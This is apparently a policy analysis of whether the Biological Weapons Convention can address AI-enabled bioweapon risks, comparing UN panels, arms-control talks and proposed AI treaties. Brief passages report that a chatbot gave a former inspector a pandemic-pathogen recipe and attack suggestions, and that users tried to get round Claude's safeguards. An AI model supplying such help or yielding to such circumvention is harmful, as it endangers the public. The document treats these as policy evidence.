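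AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up. Companies in those two countries also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. A rule on how companies train or release such models would depend far more on the US and Chinese governments than on the treaty's other 187 members.

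The balance is different for open-source models, which people can download and run almost anywhere. *The Pilot*, Pacific Forum's series of policy briefs, argues in one brief that the risks from open-source biological models threaten every state and belong to no single one, which could lead rival governments to cooperate. It also calls the BWC "significantly under-resourced" in the same brief.

### Governments that AI summits leave out

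*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that more than 20 countries acknowledged the risks of advanced AI at the 2023 British AI Safety Summit. According to a BISI summary (2026), more than 30 countries nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by over 100 experts. Most BWC members had no part in either. The UN panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A briefing in Geneva gives these countries' diplomats at least some contact with people who have that expertise. But disarmament diplomats rarely write their country's AI rules, so they still have to pass anything they learn to another ministry.

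Governments now have another place to raise AI and biology, including those that missed the AI summits. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which it describes as a "universal, inclusive forum". The panel that advises the Dialogue is limited to the "non-military domain". That month it warned that AI might help novices misuse biotechnology, but a state's weapons programme probably lies outside its mandate. The BWC is therefore still the more natural place to discuss what governments themselves might do with these tools.

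### A broad ban that nobody enforces

The treaty bans weapons according to their purpose, so delegates don't have to argue about whether an AI-designed pathogen is legal. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), from a Dutch food safety agency and a Berlin university hospital, conclude in *The INTENT Framework* that defining weapons this way sets a "resilient and future-proof standard". A new AI treaty would probably need years of negotiation to reach a comparable standard.

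A good definition can achieve little alone, as the Soviet Union showed. It had joined the BWC and was one of the three governments that looked after the treaty's formal documents. But from 1973 to 1991 it ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, which employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, according to Wasil and colleagues. Other governments learned how large it was from two scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. If the treaty's members could miss a programme that size, they are unlikely to notice a small team designing genomes on a computer.

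The duty to review science has a similar weakness. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar, and his co-authors argued in 2022 that the treaty's scope still covered the newest biology but its mechanisms for keeping up to date were "no longer fit for purpose", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That year's review conference left AI out of its decisions, which supported their argument in the case of AI. Still, the duty is useful to a delegation that wants to discuss AI, because others cannot easily claim the subject is out of order.

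### Vetoes and companies

The most obvious argument against the forum is that any of 189 governments can block a decision. Supporters can reply that a government can still attend a briefing, learn that a design tool creates a new risk, and change its own rules without anyone's consent. This is a fair reply if the main aim is to inform governments, but it is much weaker if the aim is to agree on common rules or even to set up a permanent scientific body, as Russia's intervention in December 2024 showed.

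Another objection is that the treaty binds states, whereas companies and universities build the models. The usual reply is that Article IV requires each government to prevent the banned activities within its jurisdiction. India has proposed a framework to help states do this, which covers high-risk agents, oversight of research with both peaceful and harmful uses, domestic reporting, incident management and training, according to Asianet Newsable's *Biggest gap in bioweapons governance is 'international situation'*. The list does not include AI, but a government could reasonably treat the development of some biological design tools as research that needs oversight.

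Article IV therefore answers the legal objection but not the practical one, since countries would still have to turn any agreement in Geneva into national law. The United States, which has the most AI companies, can make national rules without such an agreement. It has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* headline in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

### The speed of diplomacy

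Meyer, the Working Group's chair, made the complaint about speed himself in December 2025, when he told an Indian news agency that "science evolves at the speed of light, while diplomats move very slowly". But he thought polarised foreign policy was a bigger problem than any gap in the treaty, which suggests that a faster timetable alone would not help much.

A study cited by the UN panel found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continued, there would be between eight and fifteen doublings in the five years between review conferences. The study measured software tasks rather than biological ones, so it is not direct evidence about weapons, but it suggests how out of date a five-yearly review could become.

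The best reply is that governments need some shared understanding before they can agree on any rule. Delegates who know how a language model differs from a design tool, and what laboratory work each still requires, could respond faster after an alarming discovery and would be harder to mislead. The panel describes a dilemma in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. That strengthens the case for early discussion, because talking is a much smaller step than regulating and can reasonably begin before the evidence is complete.

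This reply can also justify almost any amount of talk, because supporters can always say that more understanding is needed. It is more convincing when someone specifies what delegates should understand by the end. Cassidy Nelson's proposal that the new science mechanism study AI first would at least produce a report that people could judge.

### James Lewis's case against starting at the UN

James Lewis argued most directly against starting at the UN. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the think tank CEPA, Lewis (2026) called proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons disconnected from reality. He thought such an agreement would need three things that were missing in August 2026.

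The first was a shared sense of danger, like the one that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and led to a generation of arms agreements. The second was a shared view that governments had to act. Lewis thought that China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, though that judgement could soon be out of date. The third was a small number of participants, because every extra country makes agreement harder. He thought the UN's membership was too diffuse for initial talks. He also opposed giving companies equal standing with states, and warned that including non-governmental participants could turn negotiations into seminars.

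The BWC's record supports Lewis's view that fewer countries could agree more easily, since a few delegations have held up a text that most of the others would accept. But a smaller group would still include some difficult governments, because Lewis says an agreement needs the leaders of the major nuclear powers, which include Russia.

Small groups can also deadlock. Wasil and colleagues describe the Wassenaar Arrangement, a much smaller group of countries that coordinates export controls by consensus. Russia used its membership to impede updates to the control lists, and other members introduced their own controls outside the group. A treaty between two countries avoids that problem but depends on their relationship. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, citing Western support for Ukraine.

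Lewis's remark about seminars describes well what outside groups do at the BWC, but not all of them would take it as a criticism. NTI argued a day later that explaining science to delegates "turns a technical debate into a negotiable one". It also thought outside groups could develop practical tools for reporting and for national rules, find gaps and share good practice. Most of this work is for the years before and after a negotiation, while Lewis was writing about the bargaining itself, where outsiders are probably less useful. A well-run seminar might still help to meet his first condition, a shared sense of danger.

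He also doubted that AI changes the threat much. He argued that biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable, hard to deliver and liable to infect the attacker, and that better designs do not remove those drawbacks. His point about the drawbacks is reasonable, at least for a government that cares about its own population. His claim that the weapons are easy to make is harder to accept after the 2025 laboratory trial, in which very few beginners completed all the tasks, with or without AI.

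Near the end of his article, Lewis asked what governments would need to add to existing agreements, including the BWC. He objected to opening UN talks on a new AI agreement, so someone could agree with him and still want AI on the BWC's agenda. However, his objection about the number of participants would also apply to a formal addition to the treaty.

### Briefings, test institutes and company safeguards

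Some experts went straight to the governments with the most influence over AI companies. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a sealed container of a dozen test tubes to a government building beside the White House. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, according to RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026). Casagrande told officials that a chatbot had given him the recipe and suggested targets and suitable weather.

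The later trial suggests how much could go wrong between having a recipe and having a weapon. But the audience at his briefing could act without asking other countries. RAND mentions that America's AI Action Plan later proposed defensive measures and that Britain's 2025 defence review prioritised chemical and biological defence. It is unclear whether the briefing influenced either document.

Governments have also founded AI safety institutes to measure the risks of advanced models. If a developer cooperates, an institute can ask its model biological questions and have specialists check the answers. Britain's institute also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The institutes have the technical access that the BWC lacks, but most countries have nothing similar. In July 2026 the UN panel still described the institutions that governments need for independent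 risk assessments as "embryonic".

Companies have produced the most concrete results. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of scientists in unnamed countries trying to use its Claude models for research that might have involved dangerous viruses or toxins. In one case, researchers were planning experiments to adapt a highly dangerous bird flu virus to mammals, according to enikos.gr's *MI5*, which draws on an analysis in The Guardian. Some users looked for ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said it had detected and blocked several attempts, according to *Quando doenças são transformadas em armas biológicas* (Último Segundo, 2026).

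The BWC has produced nothing comparable, and it has no way to monitor how anyone uses a model. But Anthropic also acknowledged that the research could serve medicine as well as weapons. A company can refuse a request without determining which purpose it serves, but a government that wants to accuse another of breaking the treaty has to determine this. The treaty also gives companies no way to report a suspicion, so a company would have to tell a government, which could then ask for consultations.

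The five cases involved trained scientists, and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London considered such users the most serious current concern. In her view, AI strengthens the expertise people already have rather than replacing it. Company safeguards may be least effective against the best-equipped users, because a state can train its own model or run an open one.

According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a RAND report proposes nine kinds of protection and similarly finds that limits on access might stop individuals with few resources but not states. States have to be deterred by convincing them that an attack would bring them too much harm and achieve too little. This need for deterrence is the strongest reason not to leave AI risk to companies. The BWC makes a state weapons programme illegal, which increases the political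 damage of being caught, but it does very little to make getting caught more likely.

### The UN's own AI panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a useful comparison because it also brings together experts from every region. The General Assembly created it in 2025. According to the page for its *Preliminary Report*, the panel published this first report on 1 July 2026, in time for the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its next annual report will inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. In December 2022, BWC members decided to develop a scientific mechanism, and they were still negotiating it four years later.

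The General Assembly can decide by vote, so no single country could have stopped the panel. The contrast suggests that the consensus rule causes more of the delay than the number of members does, which weakens Lewis's objection to the UN, at least for scientific advice. The panel's task was also easier. It covers AI as a whole and does not prescribe policy, and nobody tied its creation to a dispute over sanctions or export licences. Its members did not have to endorse every point in the report.

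There is no clear sign that the panel, the safety report, the institutes or the companies drew on discussions at the BWC, but some of the same people and organisations were involved. Vukosi Marivate and Nicole Wheeler both briefed the 2024 trial of a BWC advisory body in Trieste. Marivate sits on the UN panel, and Wheeler is among the experts named in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also names Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, and colleagues from both organisations spoke at the BWC's AI briefings. These people may well have shared ideas from the BWC with the other groups, or the reverse.

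### Fourteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Talks devoted to AI have gone no better than those at the BWC, which suggests that the BWC's difficulty is not simply that AI is a side issue there. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That treaty has 128 members and also works by consensus.

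In November 2026 a week-long conference in Geneva ended with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. States did not commit to binding rules, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. The physicist Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that governments were content to keep talking "for the 14th year", according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. Activists mainly blamed Russia and the United States. Meyer, who represented Brazil at the conference, said afterwards that "diplomats are very slow". Brazil had joined six other countries in proposing negotiations.

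These talks are evidence against the idea that shared understanding will eventually lead to rules. Delegates had discussed the subject for more than a decade, and campaigners said most countries supported work towards a treaty. But majority support was not enough under a consensus rule, and putting AI in the title of a BWC agenda item would not change that.

Some leading military powers want autonomous weapons and are developing them, so a ban would take away something they value, whereas every BWC member has already given up biological weapons, at least officially. Most proposals about AI at the BWC also ask for advice or voluntary measures, which should be easier to accept than a new prohibition. The autonomous weapons talks therefore give strong reason to doubt that the BWC will agree on binding AI rules, but less reason to doubt that it could agree on a scientific study.

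### The 1925 Geneva Protocol and other places to go

In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie reported "murmurings", only from individual delegates, about a different forum. He thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice if states moved some of the work to another treaty. The Protocol's main attraction is that it has no equivalent of the Biological Weapons Convention's Article X, so there is no cooperation mechanism to bargain over.

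Some AI questions would fit the Protocol well. After an attack, investigators would want to know who made the agent. A US biodefence commission has warned that AI could help design agents that existing methods cannot trace. Scientists advising under the Protocol could study that problem in advance.

But the Protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, not their development or possession, and it has no equivalent of the BWC's Article IV, which governments could use to justify rules for AI companies. It also has no secretariat or regular meetings, so supporters would have to build what they needed almost from nothing. Countries that want the cooperation mechanism might refuse to help because they would give up their best bargaining position. The Protocol looks more like a fallback for investigations and scientific advice if the BWC talks fail than a better forum for AI.

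Koblentz and his co-authors preferred "minilateral" strategies, in which a smaller group of willing countries acts without waiting for the rest. For example, countries with large DNA manufacturers could agree on common screening rules. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* similarly asks whether improving the treaty requires a traditional, legally binding agreement among many states. A small group could move faster, but countries outside it might see its rules as another export control club, especially if those rules limited access to AI models. The group could reduce that suspicion by explaining its rules at the BWC, where the excluded governments could at least question them.

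### What the BWC teaches people who want an AI treaty

Some researchers instead study the BWC to learn how governments might design an agreement on AI itself. They treat the treaty as an example to copy or avoid.

Wasil and colleagues treat the BWC mostly as an example to avoid. They compared it with the nuclear and chemical inspection bodies, the US–Russian nuclear arms treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement. They mainly conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification, and they cite Biopreparat as evidence of what can happen without it. They also want any governing body to include technical experts, so that it can keep up with new models, and they want countries that take part to receive benefits. The BWC promises benefits under Article X, but the promise is vague and has led to a long dispute over export licences.

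They warn that consensus can lead to gridlock. They suggest instead an agreement between the United States and China that borrows from the nuclear arms treaties, or a wider body that gives the leading AI countries permanent seats or extra decision-making power. Either would be very different from the BWC, where Samoa and the United States have the same power to object. The lesson about verification is hard to dispute, but five case studies cannot prove that one design works better than another, since the treaties differ in so many ways.

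*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) considers how such an agreement might end. It surveys arms control and environmental treaties, including the BWC, and finds that none sets specific conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. That makes sense for the BWC, because its members never expect to want biological weapons back. But many people who favour limits on AI want its benefits eventually, so they need a way to relax the limits. Finke suggests a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. Finke's example assumes that the NATO countries and China sign first, which is closer to Lewis's small group than to the BWC's 189 members.

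An AI treaty would also have to check different things from the BWC. Under the BWC, whether a state may hold an agent depends on its purpose, which outsiders can rarely see. Finke's example limits the computing power that developers may use to train a model, whatever the model's purpose. Inspectors could measure that without proving intent, although they would need access to the data centres. Governments that want an AI treaty would probably do better to write new rules than to adapt the BWC's. However, the BWC already bans AI-designed biological weapons, so these differences are no reason to exclude such weapons from it.
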